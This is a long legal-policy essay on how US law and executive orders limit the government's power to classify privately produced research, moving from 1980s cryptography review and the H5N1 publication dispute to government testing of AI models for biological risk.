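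Research grants gave the government another way to influence publication. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, about proposals from the cryptographers Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they seek NSA funding instead. The NSF funded both, but required Adleman to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected that such a requirement conflicted with its policy, and the NSF agreed to different wording for his grant. Agencies have no comparable leverage over a company that pays for its own research.

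### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered a system, supported by the NSA, that would have required researchers to submit every paper on cryptography to the agency before publication. The group rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

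Under the arrangement they recommended, the NSA invited authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each paper promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result or decline to take part.

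Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge of direct use in real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised national security concerns about two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Because submission was voluntary, this record doesn't show how many sensitive papers the agency missed. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published despite the system, and it expected the risk to grow as more private companies entered the field.

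Wallerstein doubted that the cryptography model would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work because it used cryptography itself. Biology is a far larger field. Testing the most capable AI models for biological risk is closer to cryptography in 1980, because few companies build these models and several already cooperate with CAISI. Their cooperation is voluntary, however, and they could stop sharing their results.

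### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, after several years of argument over whether open American science was helping the Soviet military. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and its general policy is to leave those results unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, federal agencies must use classification.

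Under the directive, an agency has to decide before it awards a grant whether the work needs to be classified, and reconsider periodically. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how the researchers conduct or report it unless a statute provides otherwise. Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to measure how much AI models help novices with laboratory work, and plans to publish the results. An official who finds the results alarming can't just label them sensitive and ask the team not to publish. The official has to show that the results meet the conditions for classification and get them classified, or find a statute that applies.

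The directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, whose owners ordinarily keep the results private. A developer's unpublished tests of its own model are proprietary, and the developer usually pays for them. The directive therefore neither protects those tests from government restrictions nor gives officials the power to classify them.

The George W. Bush administration confirmed in November 2001 that the directive remained in effect, and in 2010 the Defense Department told its offices to follow it. Agencies and universities still treated it as current policy in the early 2020s. Its status today is less certain than a statute's would be, because a president can revoke or replace a directive without Congress.

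### Source code as speech

Export control was the most important of the statutory exceptions for cryptographers. The government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it, and officials counted posting a program on the internet as an export. These rules applied to private work even if no one had sought a patent on it. Two lawsuits in the 1990s challenged the rules as they applied to source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

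Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he would need a license to export it, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him two to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

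In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. Lawyers can still use the majority's reasoning, but no court has to follow it. The Commerce Department, which by then administered the rules, relaxed them in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The case returned to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government indicated it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

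The decision in *Junger v. Daley* was more lasting but more cautious. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing code without a license, but required one for most of the programs in electronic form. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In April 2000 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

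The appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge because the licensing rules had changed, without ruling them unconstitutional. It explained that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. National security could be such an interest. This reasoning gives the government some room to control the release of a dangerous program, and perhaps of model weights, which people can't read as they read source code. It gives less support for stopping a company from reporting in ordinary English what its model can do, because such a report doesn't run on a computer and the government would be objecting to the information it conveys.

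## 1978 to 2009: executive orders limit classification to information the government owns, produces or controls

The patent and export laws gave officials power over private research only when someone applied for a patent or sent work abroad. The ordinary classification system covers science at any time, but only if the government owns or controls the information, produces it, or has someone else produce it. This test appears in almost the same words in the executive orders of Presidents Carter, Clinton and Obama. But the rules around it have changed, and some changes affect how much private work officials can claim to control.

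### Carter's protection for private research

*Executive Order 12065* (Carter, 1978) made the ownership-or-control test part of the definition of classified information. It also barred officials from classifying "a product of non-government research and development" until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. This restriction did not apply if the product incorporated or revealed classified information that the developer had previously received.

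Suppose a private engineer with no access to government secrets designed a voice scrambler and lent the NSA a prototype. The NSA might argue that it controlled the device because the device was in its building. That argument would fail under Carter's order, because borrowing a device does not give the borrower a proprietary interest. The NSA would have to buy the rights first, or wait for the engineer to apply for a patent and then ask for a secrecy order. If the engineer had used classified information from an earlier government job to build the scrambler, officials would not have to wait.

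Carter did not define "product", which could mean only a device or a program, or could include a research paper. The broader reading makes more sense, because it would be pointless to protect a scrambler from classification but not the paper that explained how to build it. On either reading, the protection did not clearly cover what the government learned on its own. If NSA analysts found a way to break the scrambler, their report would be a product of government research, and officials could classify it if it met the other requirements.

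The order promoted openness in other ways too. Classification normally lasted no more than six years, and only senior officials could extend it, usually to a maximum of twenty. Officials could release information that still qualified for classification if the public interest in disclosure outweighed the likely damage.

### How later presidents changed the rules

President Reagan revoked Carter's order on April 2, 1982, and replaced it with Executive Order 12356, according to a note accompanying the White House's *Executive Order No. 12065* (1978). President Clinton's order of April 17, 1995, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 12958* (1995), kept Carter's bans on classifying information to restrain competition and on classifying basic research with no clear connection to national security. But it did not include Carter's specific protection for the products of private research.

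This deletion may have changed very little. Officials cannot classify research that stays inside a company, with or without Carter's additional rule, because the government does not own, produce or control it. The rule mattered more when a company gave its work to an agency. It prevented officials from treating control as a substitute for ownership, and without it they can at least argue that control is enough.

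Clinton's order, *Classified National Security Information*, did limit that argument in another way. It defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information, or of that agency's successor, "to regulate access to the information". An agency therefore needed legal authority over the information, not just possession of it. The definition also assumed that an agency had originated the information, so it is hard to apply to a technical report that a company wrote for itself and later sent to the government.

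President George W. Bush amended Clinton's *Executive Order 12958* in 2003, adding weapons of mass destruction to the subjects that officials could classify. Clinton's original list covered scientific matters related to national security but did not mention these weapons separately. Other parts of his order did, including a provision that let officials keep information secret for more than ten years if it would help someone develop or use them.

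The White House's *Executive Order 12958, as amended* (2009) sets the Bush text beside an August 2009 draft of Obama's changes. The ownership-or-control condition is the same in both. But the Bush text has no rule against classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Carter and Clinton had both included a version of that rule, and Obama restored it.

Obama's final order repeats Clinton's definition of information almost word for word but leaves out the sentence that defined control. The White House's summary of the major changes, published with Obama's *Classified National Security Information*, mentions a new declassification center, a ban on indefinite secrecy and regular reviews of classification guides, but not control. This suggests that the drafters did not see the omission as a major expansion of the government's power, but officials cannot learn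 from the summary what "control" now means.

### The four conditions for classification

Under section 1.1(a) of the Obama administration's order, officials can classify information for the first time only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. An original classification authority makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced or controls it.
3. The information falls within at least one of eight listed categories.
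4. The authority determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Even a very dangerous discovery can therefore remain unclassified if it lacks a sufficient connection to the government, as can a government report if nobody can explain how its disclosure would cause damage.

The order defines national security as the national defense or foreign relations of the United States, and the fourth condition expressly includes defense against transnational terrorism. A general threat to public health is not enough, so an official would have to explain, for example, how a disclosure would help a foreign army or a terrorist group. The risk that a disclosure would help a domestic criminal with no foreign connections fits the definition less easily.

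When officials assess damage, they consider the information's sensitivity, value, utility and provenance, meaning where it came from. Clinton's 1995 definition did not mention provenance. Provenance can matter because a foreign government may doubt a rumor about an American weakness but believe the same claim in a Defense Department report. Officials can therefore have a reason to protect the government's version of a fact even when others have published something similar.

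The order does not create rights that a private party can enforce in court, so a company cannot sue merely because an official ignored one of the four conditions. But the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records, has an exemption that allows an agency to withhold records only if they are "in fact properly classified" under an executive order. If a requester sues over records withheld under this exemption, the court has to consider whether the agency met the conditions.

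### Owned, produced or controlled

The government needs to satisfy only one part of the ownership-or-control test. "Produced by" is the simplest part, because it covers the work of federal employees, including an agency's own report on a private company's technology.

"Owned by" is harder to apply to information than to physical property. An agency can own a paper copy of a company's report while the company still owns the trade secrets in it. The order does not specify which kind of ownership counts. If owning a copy were enough, an agency could classify the contents of a published book by buying one. A more sensible reading requires the agency to own rights in the information, at least before officials claim authority over anything beyond their own copy.

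"Produced for" most clearly covers work that the government commissions from a contractor. The order's definition of records also includes those that contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees create or maintain, but only if the agency controls them under the terms of the contract, license, certificate or grant. A federal license alone does not mean that a chemical company produces information for the government. If the company tests a compound's toxicity for its own purposes, the results are its own, but they are produced for the government if the Army hires it to run the same tests.

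It is less clear whether results are produced for the government when a company voluntarily runs and pays for the tests at an agency's request. The company produces them partly for the agency and partly for its own use. Officials could argue that information is produced for the government whenever the government is one of its intended users. That reading would let an agency make private research subject to classification just by asking for it, so a narrower reading, limited to work done on the government's behalf, seems more faithful to the legal test.

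These relationships also affect who must send potentially classified information to an agency that can decide its status. Carter's order placed that duty on employees and contractors of agencies without classification authority. Clinton's and Obama's orders extended it to licensees, certificate holders and grantees. None of the three orders imposes it on a private researcher with no such relationship to an agency.

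"Under the control of" is the most uncertain part of the test. On the broadest reading, an agency controls any information it possesses. Clinton's definition supports a narrower reading, which requires the agency to have authority to regulate access. Obama's order omits that definition. The omission does not rule out the narrower reading, but an agency could argue that it allows a broader one.

The control test would be circular if an agency could satisfy it by pointing to the limits on access that classification would impose. The agency would then control everything it decided to classify, and the test would exclude nothing. The agency's authority therefore has to come from something else, such as a contract, a statute or lawful custody of a document.

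The government can also control one copy of information without controlling another. When a company gives an agency a report, the agency can decide which federal employees may read its copy, but it does not gain authority over the copy in the company's files. The order's definition of information covers both documents and communicable knowledge, so officials could classify the agency's document without controlling every other source of the same knowledge.

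If officials disagree about what "control" means, an agency head or the director of the Information Security Oversight Office can ask the Attorney General to interpret the order. The order does not let companies request an interpretation.

### Science, system capabilities and weapons

Three of the eight categories in section 1.4 are especially relevant to dangerous private technology.

One category of classifiable information covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. This is very broad, since research on computers, vaccines or engines can relate to national security. The other conditions for classification therefore have to exclude most such research.

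Another category covers vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures, projects, plans or protection services, if they relate to national security. It is not limited to systems that the government owns. The drafters knew how to limit a category to the government's own activities, because a separate one covers only "United States Government programs" for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities. The capabilities category could therefore include a private power grid, or an AI model that CAISI has tested, but officials would still have to satisfy the ownership-or-control test before classifying anything about it.

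The order's categories also include the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. It defines these weapons by reference to a federal surveillance statute, whose definition includes biological weapons. The Bush version of this category named the weapons without specifying what about them it covered. Obama's wording plainly covers a method for producing a weapon, but a treatment for the resulting disease may fit better under the category for scientific matters.

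A biological finding could belong to all three categories without being classified. Unlike the definition of Restricted Data, these categories only describe what officials may consider for classification.

### Limits on what officials can classify

The order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to avoid embarrassing a person, organization or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. "Organization" is broad enough to include a private company. An official could not classify a report because it would embarrass a company, or because secrecy would help that company against its competitors.

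These rules are difficult to enforce because they depend on an official's purpose. An official who classifies a report because it would reveal a weakness to an enemy does not break them, even if the report would also embarrass the agency. Someone who challenges the decision has to show that the security concern was not the real reason, usually without seeing the report.

The protection for basic research is also limited. Officials may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security", but the order does not define basic research or specify how clear the relationship must be. The protection would ordinarily cover a study of how bacteria repair their DNA. It might not cover a study that identified how to make a pathogen more useful as a weapon, even if its methods were equally basic, because its relationship to national security would be much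 clearer. Officials could still classify that study only if it met all four conditions.

Officials can classify a compilation that meets the usual standards, but this power does not extend to the separate facts in it. Suppose a government analyst uses published papers to identify the weakest points in the nation's defenses against a disease. Officials could classify the analyst's compilation because a federal employee produced it, but the same rule would not let them classify the published papers or a similar compilation that a professor made independently.

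An agency that has already published a finding will have difficulty making it secret again. Carter's and Clinton's orders both prohibited officials from reclassifying information after its authorized release. Obama's order allows it only if the agency head personally approves it in writing as necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. The government must also be able to reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which will usually be impossible once a report has circulated widely on the internet.

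Information that the government has not officially released is easier to classify. An agency may classify it even after someone requests it under FOIA, provided that the agency head, the deputy head or a designated senior official participates in or directs the decision for each document. A journalist's request for an unclassified evaluation could therefore prompt officials to consider classifying it, though they would still need to show that its contents met the conditions for classification.

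People authorized to hold classified information can challenge its classification through their agency and then appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. A company could not use this procedure to challenge a report about its own product if its staff lacked permission to see the report.

These limits do not apply to Restricted Data, because the order leaves the Atomic Energy Act's requirements in place and requires agencies to handle nuclear information under that statute. The Energy Department could therefore classify Silex's private research without satisfying the ownership-or-control test. The order also preserves any protection that other laws give to information, so Congress could create a separate system for another subject without changing the order.

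### *ACLU v. Department of Defense*

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought one of the most important cases on the meaning of control. It concerned people's accounts of their own treatment, which seem even more clearly private than a company's research.

President George W. Bush revealed in September 2006 that the CIA had held and questioned fourteen suspected terrorists outside the United States. The government transferred them to the naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, and held hearings on their detention. The Defense Department published redacted transcripts. The ACLU requested the full transcripts and any records that the men had submitted. The CIA withheld everything about the detainees' capture, detention and interrogation.

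A trial judge ruled for the government in 2008. While the ACLU was appealing, President Obama prohibited the CIA's interrogation methods and released four legal memos about them. The *New York Review of Books* also published a leaked Red Cross report containing the fourteen men's accounts of their treatment. The government reconsidered the records, released one more transcript in full and revised its redactions to five other transcripts and three written statements. The trial judge ruled for the government again, and the ACLU appealed.

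No more than 50 pages were still in dispute, according to a brief by the ACLU (2010). The newly released parts included a statement by the detainee Abu Zubaydah that doctors had told him he nearly died four times. The ACLU argued that such statements revealed no intelligence method and that the government had suppressed them to conceal illegal conduct and avoid embarrassment.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in *Am. Civil Liberties Union v. U.S. Dept. of Def.* on January 18, 2011, in an opinion by Chief Judge David Sentelle. The court applied Clinton's order as amended by Bush, which had the same ownership-or-control condition as Obama's.

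The ACLU argued that the government had no authority to classify information from the detainees' own observations and experiences. Reynolds (2011) recounts in *D.C. Circuit Decision in ACLU v. Dep't of Defense* that the court found it irrelevant that the information had come from the detainees, because the government had obtained it and now controlled it. Documents from the interrogations were "in the hands of the government" and would remain under its authority even if it released the detainees.

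The court also rejected the argument that the information was already public, because the Red Cross report was not a government document and a leak to a journalist was not an official disclosure. So the government could keep withholding its own records even though similar accounts were available elsewhere. The legality of the interrogation methods did not matter either, because records of illegal activities can still be properly classified. The ban on classifying information to conceal violations of law therefore depends on why officials classify a document, not on whether it describes a crime.

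The ruling gives agencies strong support for classifying their own records of facts that came from private people. If an agency interviews a scientist about his private research, it can argue that its notes are under its control even though the scientist supplied all the facts. It could make the same argument about its records of a company's answers during an AI evaluation.

In the ACLU's *Court Rules Government Can Continue To Suppress Detainee Statements Describing Torture*, Benjamin Wizner, who argued the case for the organization, criticized the ruling and called the idea that the CIA can classify victims' descriptions of their own experiences "dangerous and far-reaching". His concern is understandable because the detainees remained in custody, and the government could control when and how they spoke to outsiders. Withholding its records therefore kept much of their testimony from the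 public.

The case was nevertheless about access to government records. The ACLU had asked a court to make agencies release documents. The government had not asked the court to stop the Red Cross from keeping its report or the magazine from publishing it. The judges did not have to decide whether the order would cover a released detainee's memories, or an account he wrote at home and never gave to the government.

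The court also moved from information to documents. The ACLU had asked who could classify the detainees' experiences, and the court answered that the government controlled the records of their interrogations. This is a sensible basis for withholding the records, but it does not show that the government controlled everyone's knowledge of the events. The government was also connected to many of the records because its personnel had conducted the interrogations and hearings. A report that a private company wrote alone and then lent to an agency would be a harder case. The closest comparison is the detainees' written statements, but the detainees wrote them in government custody.

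The government also had a procedural advantage, because courts in FOIA cases usually accept an agency's explanation for keeping national security information secret if it appears logical or plausible. Later decisions cite this ruling for that standard. A judge might examine the government's claim of control more closely if officials were trying to punish someone for disclosing private information.

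### Claims of control after disclosure

The government can usually prove easily that it controls its own documents. In another case involving the ACLU, an official named Lietzau told a court that a document was properly classified as Secret even though the government had released it to the ACLU by mistake. He certified that the government owned the information, that it was produced by and for the government, and that it had remained under government control except for that release.

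His statement covered every part of the ownership-or-control test. Even if the release had interrupted the government's control, he could still rely on the government having produced the information. The order also provides that an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information. An official could not truthfully make the same statement about research a company conducted at its own expense and kept in its own files.

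In *Ameziane v. Obama*, the government had decided that Djamel Ameziane could leave Guantanamo, and it wanted a court to treat that decision as "protected" information. Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2012) explained that the dispute raised the question of what the government could keep from the public when the detainee was "anxious to reveal it". The decision was the government's own, although it concerned Ameziane's future. The case offers only a loose comparison to a company that wants to publish a government finding about its product, because the dispute was about protected status in litigation rather than the executive order's control test.

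Obama's order still governed classification in August 2025, but a president can amend or replace it without Congress. Carter's protection for private research lasted less than four years, and a future president could also remove the requirement that the government own, produce or control the information. That would let officials apply classification markings to more information, but it would not by itself create a criminal penalty for a private person who ignored them. The order's sanctions, such as suspension without pay and loss of access to classified information, apply to federal employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. The government would need authority from outside the order to impose a general duty of secrecy on private researchers, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear information.

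## 2001 to 2025: biology gets classification officials but no secrecy statute

Executive orders let officials classify science only if the government owns, produces or controls it and an original classification authority makes the decision. Until late 2001, the federal departments responsible for health, farming and the environment had no such authority. They gained it after letters containing anthrax killed five people. But Congress did not pass a biological equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act.

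### Classification authority for civilian agencies

In the White House's *Designation Under Executive Order 12958* (December 10, 2001), President George W. Bush authorized the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) to classify information as Secret. He gave the same authority to the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in an order dated May 6, 2002, and to the Secretary of Agriculture in another dated September 26, 2002. Officials with this authority can also classify information as Confidential, but not as Top Secret.

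Under an older regulation, *Title 40 CFR 11*, EPA could write documents containing other agencies' classified information but could not classify its own information.

Bush did not explain in his orders why he chose these three agencies. HHS spokesman William Pierce expected only a "narrow subset" of documents to become classified, mainly on bioterrorism and the country's readiness for a biological attack, according to KFF Health News' *Bush Gives HHS Secretary Power to Classify Information as Secret*. President Obama kept all three grants of authority (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) but barred the Agriculture Secretary and the head of the EPA from delegating theirs (Federal Register, 2010). The HHS secretary could still delegate the power, and by 2012 four HHS officials had it.

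HHS rarely used its authority to classify information. In a review of its classification program, HHS (2012) reported that it had originally classified only about 30 documents between December 2001 and June 2012, including some drafts that it later destroyed. Six were inspector general's reports, which the department declassified during the review. Most of the others were Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessments of how to protect food production and delivery from bioterrorism. The FDA had the department's only classification guide, and one expert used it.

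The food assessments are a useful precedent for AI evaluations. Federal employees studied weaknesses in a privately owned industry, and officials classified parts of the findings. The FDA still used the results to advise food companies on improvements. An agency can therefore keep a finding secret while still giving companies some of the benefit, although HHS did not explain how much detail the companies received. A food company that studied its own factory at its own expense would have produced private information, which the FDA's new power did not cover.

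*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, took an even narrower view of that power. It described classification as applying only to work in government laboratories or under government contract, apart from nuclear information and patent applications. This understates the scope of the executive order, which also covers information that the government owns or controls. But it is correct for the ordinary case of a biologist who works with private money and shares nothing with an agency.

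### Rules on pathogens, grants and exports

Laws governing biology mostly regulate dangerous materials, federally funded research and transfers to foreigners. Each set of rules can restrict a private scientist, but none makes a biological fact secret when that scientist discovers it.

The rules on materials apply no matter who pays for the work. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required laboratories to register if they held certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The laws also barred some people from possessing select agents and provided for rules on physical security. Working out on paper how to make one of these pathogens more dangerous does not count as possessing it, and the registration rules don't stop a scientist from publishing the idea. The 2002 Act exempts records of who holds select agents from the Freedom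 of Information Act, but that exemption only lets agencies withhold their own files.

Grant rules can restrict research itself, because an agency can refuse to fund an experiment or require precautions. But much research falls outside these rules. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service report, says the federal government funded about 53 percent of basic research and 39 percent of applied research in the United States.

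Export controls are the closest thing to a secrecy law for private information. The Commerce Department's list of controlled items includes dangerous pathogens and related technical information. If a company shares controlled information with a foreign employee inside the United States, the department treats this as an export, and the company may need a license. Violations can lead to fines or prison. But the restriction depends on who receives the information, so the company can share it with an American employee without an export license.

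Fundamental research is exempt from these controls if scientists ordinarily publish it and no one reviews it for national security before publication. If an agency requires such a review as a condition of a grant, the research loses its exemption, and the university may need licenses for its foreign students to work on it. Universities therefore have a practical reason to refuse the condition, besides their objections to secrecy.

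### Why biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data

In early 2002, after the anthrax attacks, the Defense Department drafted a rule that would have required researchers to get its approval before publishing or discussing any unclassified work it sponsored. It withdrew the draft after scientists objected.

The National Academies' committee opposed both broad secrecy and a vague middle category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It recommended keeping the policy in National Security Decision Directive 189, which makes classification the means of restricting fundamental research. It also wanted experts to review seven kinds of risky experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, before the work began. Scientists and journals would decide for themselves whether to publish the results, with advice from a new federal board.

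The Energy Department's 1999 list of sensitive subjects, which set out what staff could discuss with foreigners, was broad enough to include vaccines and genome databases. In January 2000, the department's top lawyer concluded that the department could not enforce restrictions on "sensitive" information because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the department's regulations defined the term.

One explanation for the lack of a biological secrecy statute is that secrecy would damage medicine and defense. The same basic research can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, so restricting it would slow work on both. Most major universities prohibit classified research on campus, and the National Academies warned that under secrecy the government would lose the graduate students and young researchers who do much of the work. Scientists might also avoid studying infectious diseases, the field where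 the country most needs them to prepare for an attack. The Academies' committee concluded that mandatory controls would be "difficult and expensive with little likely gain in genuine security".

The volume of research would make controls expensive. The American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals alone published about 6,000 papers a year. Other countries did similar research, so American restrictions would leave much of the same knowledge available elsewhere.

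The other explanation is that the government never had the monopoly on biology that it had on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons designers work in government laboratories and accept secrecy as part of the job, and a country needs industrial plants to make the material for a bomb. The American biological weapons program, based at Fort Detrick in Maryland, was always a small part of the government's support for biology, and it ended by 1970. Most biologists worked for universities, hospitals and companies and had little experience with security agencies.

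These explanations are closely connected, because secrecy does much less harm when almost everyone who needs the information already works for the government. In 1954, when Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, it made nuclear information easier to release. Biology already had a large private industry and millions of patients who depended on its results.

Neither explanation rules out a narrow statute that covers a few especially dangerous findings. The microbiology society's journals received 13,929 manuscripts in 2002, specially screened 313 papers on select agents, and sent only two to the full publications board, so screening for a short list of subjects was manageable. But a short list can leave out important results. In 2001, researchers working on pest control unexpectedly found a way to defeat a vaccine against mousepox, which raised fears that someone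 could do the same with smallpox. A law limited to known human pathogens might not have covered their paper.

### The H5N1 papers

The main test of this system came in late 2011, when two research groups tried to publish papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. H5N1 rarely spreads between people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both groups had altered the virus so that it could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted to the American journal *Science*.

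The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, had funded both projects. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH did not know the results could be dangerous until the researchers submitted their papers.

HHS consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts much like the one the National Academies had proposed. The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) calls this recommendation "unprecedented". The board also urged the government to create a secure way to share the full results with scientists and health officials who needed them.

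HHS passed the request to the authors and journals but had no power to enforce it. It had once tried and failed to discourage a journal from publishing a different paper. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* agreed to wait, but reserved judgment on whether to cut the papers until the government explained how legitimate researchers would get the missing details, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

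Under National Security Decision Directive 189, classification was the obvious legal alternative to a voluntary request. It is unclear whether HHS formally considered classifying these two papers. Classification would have suited them poorly for several reasons.

Both groups had federal funding, so officials could have argued that the groups produced the results for the government. The strength of that argument would have depended on the funding terms, since a contract usually buys work for the government, while a grant often supports a scientist's own research. Officials could also have faced the objection that the order protects some basic research from classification.

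Even if HHS had won that argument, classification would have come too late. By the time the government learned of the danger, one paper was at a British journal and the other had come from a Dutch laboratory, so an American classification marking could not have controlled every copy. Classification would also have defeated part of the board's purpose, because foreign health officials would have needed American permission to see results that could help them watch for a pandemic.

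The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export license before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the license in April 2012. Unlike compliance with the American request, the license was legally required, regardless of who had funded or owned the research. But the requirement applied only to sending the paper out of the country and did not make the findings secret within the Netherlands.

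In February 2012 a World Health Organization expert panel recommended publishing both papers in full. The panel worried that secrecy would break an international bargain under which countries share flu samples and receive some of the benefits of research on them. If those countries stopped sending samples, scientists would find it harder to track new strains.

The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions. Its members talked to the authors, saw unpublished data on the disease, and received a classified briefing on the security risks. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further revisions.

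The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse of the research in the near term. They also expected the findings to help health officials monitor the virus, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term and that its public health benefits would come later. Both sides still wanted a secure way to share sensitive results, but HHS had found no workable system for these papers.

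NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced on April 20 that he and the HHS secretary agreed with the board, *The Scientist* reported. Both journals then published the papers. The government classified its own briefing about the threat but let the research become public. *Nature* later said it would not cut key details from future papers or limit access to them, while *Science* supported an international system for sharing restricted results.

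The dispute is good evidence that voluntary requests can delay publication, since both journals waited for months. It is weaker evidence about whether they can stop publication, because the board changed its mind before either journal had to decide whether to publish against its advice.

### Federal research policy after H5N1

To catch dangerous research earlier, the Obama administration required agencies in March 2012 to review the work they conducted or funded on certain pathogens and toxins, and to agree on precautions for risky projects. If those precautions were not enough, an agency could classify the research, end its funding or ask researchers to withhold details voluntarily. NIH reviewed 785 projects and designated ten as especially risky, seven of them on influenza.

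The biologist Richard Ebright welcomed the early reviews but criticized the lack of independent oversight, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The agencies that funded the research would judge its dangers themselves. The policy also did not apply to privately funded research.

The government added a policy for universities and other research institutions in 2014, and in 2017 it issued guidance on research with pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The Biden administration combined these rules in a 2024 policy that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's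 *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways.

The deadline passed in early September without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that month. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, and prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might meet the definition, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. This review partly answers Ebright's criticism, although the funding agency still makes the final decision. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

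The new policy also gives agencies more information about private research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report once a year any privately funded work that meets or might meet the definition. Agencies will treat these reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. A report gives the agency a copy of private information, but the policy does not say that receiving it gives the agency control over the underlying research.

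One provision goes further toward secrecy by directing institutions that receive this funding to avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security. The policy does not define such information, and a cautious university could read the phrase to cover results that no official has classified. That would bring back much of the vagueness the National Academies warned about in 2004, and it is in tension with National Security Decision Directive 189.

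The U.S. government only "strongly" encourages institutions that receive no federal funding to take similar precautions. It warns that ignoring them may affect eligibility for future grants and contracts. The government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute, and has asked a working group to consider legislation and other ways to manage privately funded work. Even a complete ban on such experiments would not automatically make their results secret.

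The policy treats computer-based research more leniently. Scientists may use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions apply once a researcher proposes to make a dangerous agent from the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the White House science office will convene agencies to monitor how AI affects biology, but that the policy does not ban AI from hazardous biological projects. A company that tests its own AI model's biological capabilities without federal life-science funding therefore has no duty under the policy to report the results or keep them secret.

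## 2023 to 2026: applying Executive Order 13526 to government tests of AI models for biological risk

Several leading developers nonetheless voluntarily let the government test their models, and those tests produce findings that officials could classify. It is not publicly known whether officials have ever classified a biological finding about a company's model. A worked example shows most clearly how Executive Order 13526 would apply, but the example depends on how the tests take place and who ordered them.

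### The testing agreements

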